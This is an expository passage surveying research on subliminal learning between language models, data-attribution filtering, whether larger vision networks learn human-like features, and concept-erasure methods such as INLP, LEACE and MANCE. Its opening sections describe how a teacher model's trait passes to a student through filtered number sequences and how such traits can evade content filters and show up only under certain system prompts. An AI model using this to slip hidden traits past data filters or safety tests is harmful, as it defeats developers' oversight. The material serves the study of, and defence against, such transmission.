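The link is probably not pure accident either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how a student's answers changed for 30 related traits, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald, a student's probability of answering "green" could rise by a larger factor than that of answering "emerald". In 75 percent of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Teachers with similar traits also tended to shift their numbers in similar ways, which a purely random link would not produce. The effect of adding the teacher's direction predicted these gains fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 in Qwen2.5. Measures based on entangled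 tokens did much worse, at −0.13 to 0.44.

So a signal that looks bizarre in the text can be fairly simple inside the model, at least when a steering vector produced it. The evidence for instructed teachers is mixed. Even where the signal is simple, researchers can find the direction and switch it off, but they may never find a reason why it favours 087 over some other number. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that short explanations of such links may not exist. Similarly, anyone can look up a person's number in a telephone directory, but nothing about the name explains the digits.

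### How brittle is the effect?

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each table of weights. Each correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 64,000 adjustable numbers.

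Nief and colleagues varied the rank in Qwen2.5-7B. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both faded at higher ranks. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights at once.

Subliminal learning also depended on irrelevant words in the prompt. Qwen's default system prompt states the model's name and maker. One student was fine-tuned with that prompt on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It named the wolf 50 percent of the time when tested with the prompt and 13 percent with an empty system prompt, compared with 9 percent before fine-tuning. Most of the effect came from the model's processing of the word "Qwen". Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

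Blank and colleagues also saw no effect in three models when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every weight. However, Tang and colleagues obtained the effect in Pythia-160M using both full training and plain gradient descent, with a much higher step size, so the effect can occur without LoRA. Pythia-160M is much smaller than the models Blank and colleagues used and was not trained as a chat assistant, so it is still unclear how easily the effect arises under full training in large models.

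Brittleness helps developers because it makes a trait unlikely to spread through every dataset that a model writes. But it also makes safety tests less reliable, since a student could pass under one system prompt and show the trait under another.

### Filtering by effect instead of content

If reading the data does not reveal the trait, a developer could try to find the examples responsible for it by their effect on the model. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (September 2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three such methods on models with 1, 3 and 7 billion weights, using three target animals for each model.

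The methods compare gradients, which give the direction in which a piece of text would push the weights during training. Let g be the gradient for a number in the training data and q the gradient for the answer "dog". If the two point the same way, training on the number should make "dog" more likely. The simplest method takes the cosine of the angle between them. EK-FAC, the most elaborate of the three, estimates gᵀH⁻¹q, where H describes how sharply the penalty curves in each direction. This correction matters because the same push can affect different weights very differently.

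EK-FAC worked well in some cases. For dogs in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, training on the top-ranked tenth of the numbers produced as strong a preference as training on all of them, but the ranking was much less informative for elephants in that model. Weckbecker and colleagues scored each setting by training one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, then dividing the difference between them by the full effect of fine-tuning. EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when ranking single numbers. When it ranked whole replies, its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The simpler methods showed no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

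Selecting divergence tokens was usually more effective, but finding them requires several comparison teachers with other favourite animals. EK-FAC requires a list of answers that show the unwanted trait. Both methods therefore require someone to already suspect the right kind of trait, so they do not cover the unknown problems Olah worried about.

These results show that a developer can remove all visible references to a trait from the training data and still train a model that acquires it. This is a problem for some filters, though not necessarily for those that keep harmful topics out of a model's initial training. The results do not show that a concept deleted from a trained model survives in other patterns. Blank and colleagues came closest to testing this when they reset the student's learned direction, which removed most of the behaviour. The remaining behaviour could come from the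 same direction in other layers, so it is not clear evidence of proxies.

### Strange methods that people have decoded

The link between owls and 087 may have no short explanation, but some other strange methods inside language models do. For example, language models seem to add numbers differently from the familiar way people do it on paper.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent a number partly as positions on several circles. The positions repeat every 10 numbers on one circle and every 100 on another. Each unit on the circle of 100 is 3.6 degrees, so to add 27 and 35, a model would turn 97.2 degrees and then another 126, reaching 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. On the circle of 10, the same sum ends at the position of 2. A rough reading of the circle of 100 might only narrow the answer to between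 59 and 65, but 62 is the only number in that range that ends in 2. The turning takes ordinary multiplication and subtraction, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described a less orderly method in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced much of several models' arithmetic to single units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make the answers that fit it more likely. In an invented example, one unit might boost answers between 55 and 65, and another might boost answers ending in 2. Neither unit can do the sum alone, but 62 is the only answer that both boost.

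The two accounts differ on how systematic the models are, but a model could combine the methods, since a unit that favours answers ending in 2 has activity that also repeats every 10 numbers. Nobody designed these methods and few people would have guessed them, yet researchers could describe them in terms that a schoolchild knows. Understanding a method does not make it easy to remove, though. If addition depends on many narrow rules, deleting one that a designer understands perfectly may lower the model's accuracy on only a few sums.

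## Do larger networks learn stranger features or more human ones?

The claim is about very large networks, but most of the experiments described so far used small ones. Their results overstate the problem for today's largest models if networks rely less on strange patterns as they grow, and understate it if networks rely on them more.

A larger network can mean one with more weights (also called parameters), one trained on more data, or one trained with more computing power. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of examples processed. With the same computing power, a network with ten times as many weights can therefore process only about a tenth as many examples. Many published comparisons use networks that differ in all three ways, as well as in design and training method, so any of these differences could cause a trend across the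 networks.

### Shape against texture

The best-known test of whether networks recognise objects as people do comes from Geirhos and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues, who also used it, describe pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The viewer has to choose one of 16 categories. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score for these cue-conflict images:

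shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture)

The shape bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gives the shape 60 times in 100, the texture 20 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 75 percent. So does a network that gives the shape 15 times, the texture 5 times and something else 80 times, although it recognises far less.

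When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people almost always choose the shape, with scores of 96 to 99 percent in different reports. Early networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) gives 20 to 30 percent as the typical shape bias of vision models and reports 87 percent for one version of its 22-billion-weight model, the highest score for any vision model at the time. Dehghani and colleagues fine-tuned three versions at different image resolutions. The one with the highest shape bias also came closest to human accuracy, but another made the most human-like errors.

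This is the most direct evidence against the idea that very large networks learn stranger features than small ones. But it doesn't show that the extra weights caused the change, because this transformer also learned from about 4 billion images, thousands of times as many as ImageNet contains. Training can shift a network from texture toward shape without any increase in size. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with language as well as images relied much more on shape than standard image networks, which relied mainly on texture.

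Results for models that combine vision and language are less encouraging. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relation between shape bias and the size of the language model. Within families such as LLaVA and InternVL, a larger language model raised or lowered shape bias by a few percentage points. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, had one of the lowest scores in the study. However, these systems first process a picture with a separate image network, which need not grow with the language model, so the comparison is a weak test of whether a larger image network would process images more like a person does.

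Researchers have also criticised the test itself. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows that some of the supposed textures contain recognisable outlines of the object they came from, so a network that gives the "texture" answer may be responding to a shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to forcing a choice between two cues, because a network may prefer texture when the cues conflict and still perform well without it. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in ordinary pictures and measured how well networks and people performed.

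By this measure, convolutional networks, the older design that scans a picture with small filters, relied mainly on local shape. Newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance considerably. Reliance also varied with the kind of picture: networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images more on texture. Small networks already used shapes, though mostly small local ones, so the familiar account in which networks begin with texture and learn about shape as they grow is too simple.

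### Do large models come to agree with one another?

Larger networks might also learn less strange features because they all model the same world. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text.

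*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains how they measured this. They took 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of the ten that the two lists share. Two unrelated models would score about 1 percent (10 out of 1,023). Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image networks.

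The same critique found that this trend weakens as the collection grows towards a million pictures. This is probably because the nearest neighbours of a beach in a small collection are other seaside scenes, so two models can have the same neighbours if they match only on the broad topic. A million pictures include many beaches, so the closest ten will be the same only if both models represent finer details in the same way. The unnamed patterns in the claim could well be among those details.

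Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measures that compare whole representations can rate wider networks as more alike even when the networks have nothing in common. One such measure, CKA, takes each model's table of similarities between all pairs of inputs and measures how well the two tables match. If two models with d units per layer produce only random numbers for n inputs, the standard form of CKA gives a score of about d/(n + d) instead of zero. With 1,024 inputs, the score is 0.33 for models with 512 units and 0.80 for models with 4,096 units.

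To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so each picture had the wrong caption, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in whole representations disappeared. The representations still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how close they were. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures based on neighbours still rise clearly with scale after the correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats the wider question as open, because corrected CKA still trends in the same direction as language models grow when researchers prepare the data as Huh and colleagues did.

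The remaining evidence supports a modest kind of convergence, which makes it less likely that every large network becomes strange in its own way. Many networks could still share patterns that people lack, since two networks trained on similar photographs could learn the same shortcut. Agreement between image networks and language models is somewhat more reassuring, because people chose the words in the captions.

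### Where people look and where networks look

The case for stranger features comes mostly from a group at Brown University that compares which parts of a picture people and networks use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of an ImageNet picture that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a network has to name the object from those parts alone. Averaging the players' marks gives a map of which pixels people consider important.

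For each of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues made a matching map from the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. They divided the rank correlation between the two maps by 0.66, the correlation between one half of the players and the other. A score of 100 percent therefore means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

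DenseNet121's maps matched people's maps best, but only by 38 percent. The match got worse among more accurate networks. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8 percent, matched by 22 percent. So did BagNet33, which recognises pictures from small patches and is only 63 percent accurate. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture.

A gradient is an imperfect record of what a network uses because it describes the effect of tiny changes, and the shifted-label experiments showed that tiny changes can affect patterns people cannot see. A network could rely mainly on a dog's face and still have a noisy gradient. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a second test that did not use gradients. They showed 199 people pictures in which between 1 and 100 percent of the important pixels were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether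 each contained an animal. They measured how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more pixels appeared. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people, and BagNet33 was the closest match.

Networks can become more accurate without this divergence. Fel and colleagues retrained several networks with an added penalty for importance maps that differed from people's. In a vision transformer, the match rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and accuracy rose by 4 percent. They suggest that some of the recent gains on ImageNet may come from shortcuts in the dataset. If so, training for the benchmark made the networks stranger, and a larger network trained for another purpose would not necessarily diverge from people.

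### Predicting what a monkey's brain does

Other studies compare networks with activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system that responds to objects. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. They fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's activity from the numbers in one of the network's layers, then test it on pictures left out of the fitting. They divide the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows, and keep the best layer's score.

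Among early networks, accuracy on ImageNet correlated strongly with success at predicting these neurons (0.92), although the relation was weaker among the best networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys and found that the relation had reversed. A small ConvNext with 74.3 percent accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9 percent. The recordings covered many positions within each picture, but they used only 14 pictures per monkey and came from brain areas chosen because they respond to faces, so these data alone are a narrow basis for the conclusion.

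A later, wider comparison, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), reports that networks predicted the neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent. At that point they accounted for roughly half of the variation in neural activity, and more accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, released in 2023 and better than people at labelling ImageNet pictures, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. The match with people's ClickMe maps also rose and then fell, peaking with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks.

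Linsley, Feng and Serre blame scaling. They write that networks of human-level accuracy rely on new and "often inscrutable" strategies. Their own analysis only weakly supports the claim that size is responsible. They split the networks into a less accurate and a more accurate group and looked for design choices that explained the differences in neural match. They found none in the more accurate group, where they tested factors including the number of weights, the number of layers and the variety of the training data. If extra weights made networks less like a brain, networks with more weights should tend to score lower in this group. The decline in neural match follows accuracy on ImageNet, which engineers have raised in many ways besides adding weights.

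Many of the strange cues are also easy to name, such as the background textures, watermarks and labels within the picture that the 2025 article mentions. These studies are good evidence that networks rely on proxies, but they contain little evidence that the proxies become harder to name as networks grow.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what size itself does, researchers have to train networks that differ in nothing else. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image networks, varying the number of weights and the number of training pictures separately. Their largest standard design, ViT-L, has about 300 million weights. They compared each network with neurons in four areas of the monkey visual system, and with the pattern of mistakes that primates make when they sort 240 pictures. Writing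 C for training computation in units of 10¹³ operations, they fitted these curves:

- match with primate behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)
- match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

The behavioural curve approaches a perfect match, but slowly. Ten times as much computation closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. The neural curve levels off at 0.48 no matter how much computation is used. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

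Adding training data improved the match more than adding weights did. With ten times as much computation, the best overall match is estimated to come from using about five times as many training examples and twice as many weights. In networks trained without labels, the behavioural match also kept improving while the neural match levelled off.

The neural match in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments reached a plateau but did not fall. Linsley and colleagues, who did find a decline, compared networks from many laboratories with different training methods. The contrast suggests that something in those methods, not size alone, caused the decline. Alternatively, Gokce and Schrimpf's networks may not have been accurate enough for a decline to appear.

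In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, on the same 1.7 billion images for the same number of steps. They then used each network to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The scores in the table are correlations averaged over the scanned brain regions, including many that respond weakly to pictures.

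| Weights | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Larger networks matched the brain slightly better, by about 11 percent for 52 times as many weights, and the improvement came mostly from regions involved in later stages of processing. The table leaves out the version with 7 billion weights, which trained for longer. Its average in a separate analysis was about 0.09, which may not be comparable but gives no sign of a further rise.

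The kind of training data also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-weight network on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells. The copy trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best. A network's representations therefore depend partly on whether its training images show the sort of things people see, and adding weights doesn't change what those images show.

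### The same answers for different reasons

A large network can answer more like a person while relying less on the evidence people use. For example, suppose every picture in an online collection of animal photographs has the photographer's website in the corner, and each photographer specialises in one species. A person identifies the species from the animal, and a network identifies it from the website. One photograph in ten is too blurred for either to be legible, so the person and the network both get that one wrong and the other nine right. Their answers and errors match perfectly, but their importance maps have nothing in common.

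Even agreement on errors needs careful measurement, because two accurate viewers will agree most of the time by chance. If a person and a network are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 percent of pictures and both wrong on 1 percent, which makes 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

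If the two actually agree on 91 percent of pictures, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always fail on the same pictures.

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), fine-tuning on altered pictures increased a ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less like people's, as measured by κ. It also increased a vision transformer's shape bias, but did not significantly change how closely the transformer's errors matched people's.

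The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different measurements. The 22-billion-weight transformer did well on tests of answers and errors, while Fel and colleagues measured the evidence that networks use, and Linsley and colleagues measured both evidence and brain activity. Linsley, Feng and Serre themselves accept that more accurate networks have come to make more human-like decisions and errors. Evidence matters most for concept removal, because the network in the photograph example would keep naming animals correctly after an auditor deleted everything it knew about fur and hooves.

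### Does understanding get easier and then harder?

The curve that Hubinger attributed to Olah predicts that image networks' concepts become easier for people to understand as the networks improve, up to about human level. The match with ClickMe maps and monkey neurons rises and falls in a similar way, but how easily people can understand a network is different from how closely it resembles a person. For example, a watermark detector can be easy to understand while being nothing like human vision.

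In *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah later listed the observations behind the curve. For handwritten digits, a network with no hidden layer is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks for small pictures are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet is noticeably easier. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. The networks also differ in data and design, so the sequence has the same weakness as the comparisons of how well networks match the brain.

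He also offered explanations that have little to do with capability. Networks trained on small datasets may memorise individual pictures, which produces features that make sense to nobody. Larger networks may have less superposition because they have more units in which to store features separately. If either explanation is right, strange-looking units in small networks are not evidence about whether concepts become alien in the most capable ones.

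In a forum review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan doubted even the rising part. He wrote that powerful classifiers seem to use nearly human concepts, but that researchers did not know how the networks construct them. Pictures designed to maximally activate a unit can look like nothing at all, which suggests that people do not really understand the unit. He added that a network could use simple concepts that are hard to find in its weights, just as neuroscientists cannot read ordinary human concepts from the wiring of a brain.

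Neel Nanda objects that tiny image networks are very hard to interpret, but single-layer transformer language models turned out to be fairly easy, and easier than large ones. The curve's defenders can reply that these small models belong with linear regression, on the easy stretch at the far left, and that today's large models are still in the valley. But if every hard-to-interpret model counts as still in the valley, no language model can contradict the curve. Another commenter proposed a testable version, in which people understand more of models' abilities in total as the models grow, but a smaller share of them. The falling share would be the problem for a designer who wants to delete a dangerous ability, even if the concepts people didn't understand were not alien.

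### The missing experiment

The better-controlled studies found no sign that adding weights alone makes image networks less human-like. They suggest that as networks grow, their behaviour slowly becomes more like people's, while their match to brain activity improves slightly or stops improving. These studies covered networks with up to about a billion weights, and they measured resemblance to people rather than reliance on unnamed patterns. For language models, the evidence on size consists of informal impressions of which models are easier to interpret, and convergence scores that compare models with one another instead of with people.

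A direct test of how size affects the features a network learns would be to train one architecture at several sizes on the same data, remove the same known cues from the inputs, and measure how much accuracy each network retains. Wang and colleagues came close when they compared frequency shortcuts in ResNet18 and ResNet50, but they used only two sizes, both small, which is too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

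## What does erasing a concept mathematically guarantee?

Concept erasure changes a representation inside a network, unlike filtering and masking, which remove cues from the network's input. Some erasure methods come with a proof, so they provide the strongest available evidence on whether a concept has been removed. But the proofs cover only the information about the concept that remains in the representation, and only for specific kinds of probe.

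### Deleting one direction after another

A linear probe multiplies each number in a representation x by a weight and adds the results to a constant, giving a score b + w·x. Early attempts to remove gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, used a direction chosen by hand, such as the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict gender and deletes each representation's component along the probe's weights, so that the probe gives every word the same score. A new probe can usually still predict gender from what is left, so INLP repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common class.

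On one set of word embeddings, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy at classifying words as male-associated or female-associated from 100 to 49.3 percent. A small neural network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0 percent correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, because INLP protects only against linear probes.

INLP takes many rounds because the best probe's weights point in a different direction from the difference between the class averages. In the earlier example of a visible and a faint measurement, the most accurate classifier weights them 1 and 40. Deleting the direction (1, 40) removes almost all of the faint measurement but leaves the visible one almost unchanged, so a new probe can still use it. Deleting the direction (1, 0.1), which joins the two class averages, makes the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat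 around the Bush* (2022) proposed this method and found that a single deletion protected against linear probes about as well as INLP's many rounds.

### When no linear probe can beat a guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages are exactly what linear erasure requires. Let X be the representation and Z the label for the concept. The following statements are equivalent:

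- For every convex penalty, no linear probe achieves a lower average penalty than the best constant guess.
- The average of X is the same for every value of Z.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their averages. A penalty is convex if the penalty for an average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. The logarithmic penalty that researchers usually use to train probes is convex.

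Suppose the average of X is the same in every class, and take any linear probe. Because the penalty is convex, the probe's average penalty within a class is at least the penalty for its average score in that class. That average score is b + w·(average of X in the class), which is the same for every class. Always guessing that score therefore does at least as well as the probe.

For the other direction, when a label Z is 0 or 1, the best constant guess is p, the share of cases in which Z is 1. At that guess, the gradient of the average logarithmic penalty with respect to the probe's weights is E[(p − Z)X], which equals −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, moving the weights slightly in its direction lowers the penalty, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

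Many transformations bring the covariance to zero, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. It is the inverse square root of Σ_XX, the table of covariances among the coordinates of X. P keeps only the part of the whitened data that lies along WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ holds the covariances between X and Z, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts from x the part that covaries with the concept. For a concept with two values, that part lies along a single direction.

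LEACE can delete far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used each method to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, a 2018 language model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360 and still left the erasure incomplete.

The guarantee can mean little in practice, as the nurse-and-doctor example shows. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a person's true occupation y (+1 for a nurse, −1 for a doctor) and gender z (+1 for a woman, −1 for a man), which match in 80 percent of cases and have a covariance of 0.6. LEACE sets the gender coordinate to zero and replaces the occupation coordinate with y − 0.6z.

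| Person | Share of people | Remaining number |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 40% | 0.4 |
| Woman, doctor | 10% | −1.6 |
| Man, nurse | 10% | 1.6 |
| Man, doctor | 40% | −0.4 |

The average is zero for both women and men, so the erasure is perfect by the theorem's standard. But each number belongs to only one combination of gender and occupation, so it reveals both. Even a cut-off at zero classifies gender correctly 80 percent of the time. The theorem allows this because counting mistakes is not a convex penalty. A linear probe trained with the logarithmic penalty would not detect gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC: some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. In this example the AUC for gender is 0.64.

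A classifier that answers "nurse" whenever the remaining number is positive would still give that answer for 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men. With BERT's representations of real biographies, however, LEACE reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose to 0.158 after Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier.

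### Concepts hidden in products

Linear erasure can also leave a representation unchanged even when the concept can be read from it exactly. Let s and z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the representation be (s, sz). The two coordinates are equal when z is +1 and opposite when z is −1, so their product is always z. But each coordinate averages zero for both values of z, so Σ_XZ is zero, LEACE subtracts nothing, and INLP finds no useful probe.

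A network can recover z without multiplying, because z = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/2, and four ordinary hidden units can compute the two absolute values. A later layer could therefore make the hidden concept readable by a linear probe again.

The same structure can occur in ordinary data. If s is a person's occupation and z is gender, the second coordinate could be a habit of phrasing that marks women among nurses and men among doctors but is uncorrelated with gender over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a probe can still predict gender among nurses alone even when the dataset as a whole is protected, so in some experiments they trained each probe on people from a single occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise requires erasure to hold within each category of the main task.

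Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing to deal with later layers. It fits LEACE to the first layer, applies it, fits a new version to the resulting second layer, and so on. If one layer turns a product into a linear signal, the next application of LEACE removes that signal. Scrubbing parts of speech made language models with up to 30 billion weights much worse at predicting text, while deleting random directions had little effect. The paper leaves open whether a network trained under such scrubbing would learn to encode the concept only nonlinearly.

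### Erasing averages and covariances

The two coordinates of (s, sz) have a covariance of +1 when z is +1 and −1 when z is −1. A quadratic probe can detect this difference because it can use products of two coordinates. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the LEACE theorem to such probes. Polynomial probes of degree N can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every product of up to N coordinates has the same average for each value of the concept.

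QLEACE gives every class the same averages and covariances while changing the data as little as possible. If two equally common classes have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 3, it doubles each point's distance from the average in the first class and multiplies that distance by two-thirds in the second, so that both have a standard deviation of 2.

Adding one more variable defeats quadratic erasure. Let s, t and z be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the representation be (s, t, stz). For either value of z, the three coordinates average zero, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. QLEACE therefore leaves the representation unchanged, even though multiplying its three coordinates gives z. The same construction with more variables hides z from probes of any chosen degree. Erasure could also equalise the averages of higher-order products across values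 of z, but this soon becomes impractical, since a representation of 4,096 numbers has about 11.5 billion different products of three.

These examples prove that a concept can survive erasure, but networks may not store concepts this way. Networks tend to learn from averages and covariances before more complicated statistics, so a pattern that appears only in products of many terms may be hard for them to learn. To test what networks learn without the simple statistics, Quirke and Belrose used the class of each CIFAR-10 picture as the concept. They erased it from the pixels and trained new networks to name the class anyway. The table gives the area under each network's learning curve, and a larger area means the class was harder to learn.

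| Network | Nothing erased | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 (transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Linear erasure slowed learning in every case, though hardly at all for ConvNeXt. Widening the networks beyond about 1,000 units did not make the erased pictures easier to learn. With QLEACE, ConvNeXt learned the class much more easily than it did from the original pictures. Its penalty stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply.

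Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE uses each picture's class to decide how to stretch it, and the stretching leaves traces of the class in the result. In the example where the two classes have different standard deviations, if the original distances from the mean were whole numbers, they would now be 2 apart in one class and two-thirds apart in the other, and a network could learn to recognise the spacing. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns of the same danger in a version of LEACE that uses the true label, and recommends against training deep networks on that version's output.

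Quirke and Belrose also tried adjusting the pixels directly until they had removed nearly everything a quadratic probe could use to identify the class. This did not backfire, but people could still easily recognise what the pictures showed.

### Kernels and stronger probes

Another approach is to add features that make the nonlinear part of a concept linear. A kernel is a formula that measures the similarity of two representations as if each were a much longer list of features. For a representation with two coordinates, the features of one common kernel include the coordinates' squares and their product. The z in (s, sz) then becomes a single feature, which a linear method can delete.

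Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested seven kinds of kernel for erasing gender from word embeddings. They removed gender from the longer list of features each kernel produces, then trained a network to find ordinary embeddings whose features matched the edited list. Before erasure, probes using any of the kernels predicted gender with more than 99 percent accuracy. Afterwards, probes with the same kernel and settings as the erasure averaged between 49 and 75 percent, depending on the kernel. But a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97 percent accuracy, whichever kernel they had used for erasure. A probe using a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98 percent.

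They attribute the failure to differences in the features that each kernel and choice of settings defines. The last step of the method may also contribute. The product of two coordinates cannot change while both stay fixed, so there may be no ordinary representation that matches the erased list, in which case the network can only approximate it. Whatever the cause, protection against one nonlinear probe was not evidence of protection against others.

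*Shielded Representations* (2023) dispenses with a fixed list of features. Its method, IGBP, trains a neural network as the probe and moves each representation towards the point where that probe is undecided:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the probe's score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The method then trains a new probe and repeats the step. In the example (s, sz), if f is the product x₁x₂, each step halves both coordinates, so (1, 1) becomes (½, ½) and then (¼, ¼). The representation shrinks towards zero and loses s along with z, although s carries no information about z. Setting only the second coordinate to zero would erase z and keep s.

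Newer methods are designed to avoid this damage. Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the representation and the concept while keeping the information needed for a chosen task. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out that Obliviator's output can differ in length from the original representation, in which case it can't be put straight back into the network.

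The MANCE method assumes that representations of natural inputs lie close to a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For each representation, it finds the nearest unedited neighbours and the main directions in which they differ. It then moves the representation only along those directions, by a small fraction of the distance to the neighbours, to make the concept harder for a nonlinear probe to detect. It trains a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest difference in covariance between the classes.

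Avitan and colleagues compared methods on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, erasing gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or safety from a middle layer. The table shows results when erasure was allowed to lower a probe's accuracy on a second concept, which was meant to be kept, by at most three percentage points. Leakage is a new nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Each count covers only the cases in which the method stayed within the limit.

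| Method | Average leakage, in points | Cases reduced to chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| LEACE plus covariance step | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

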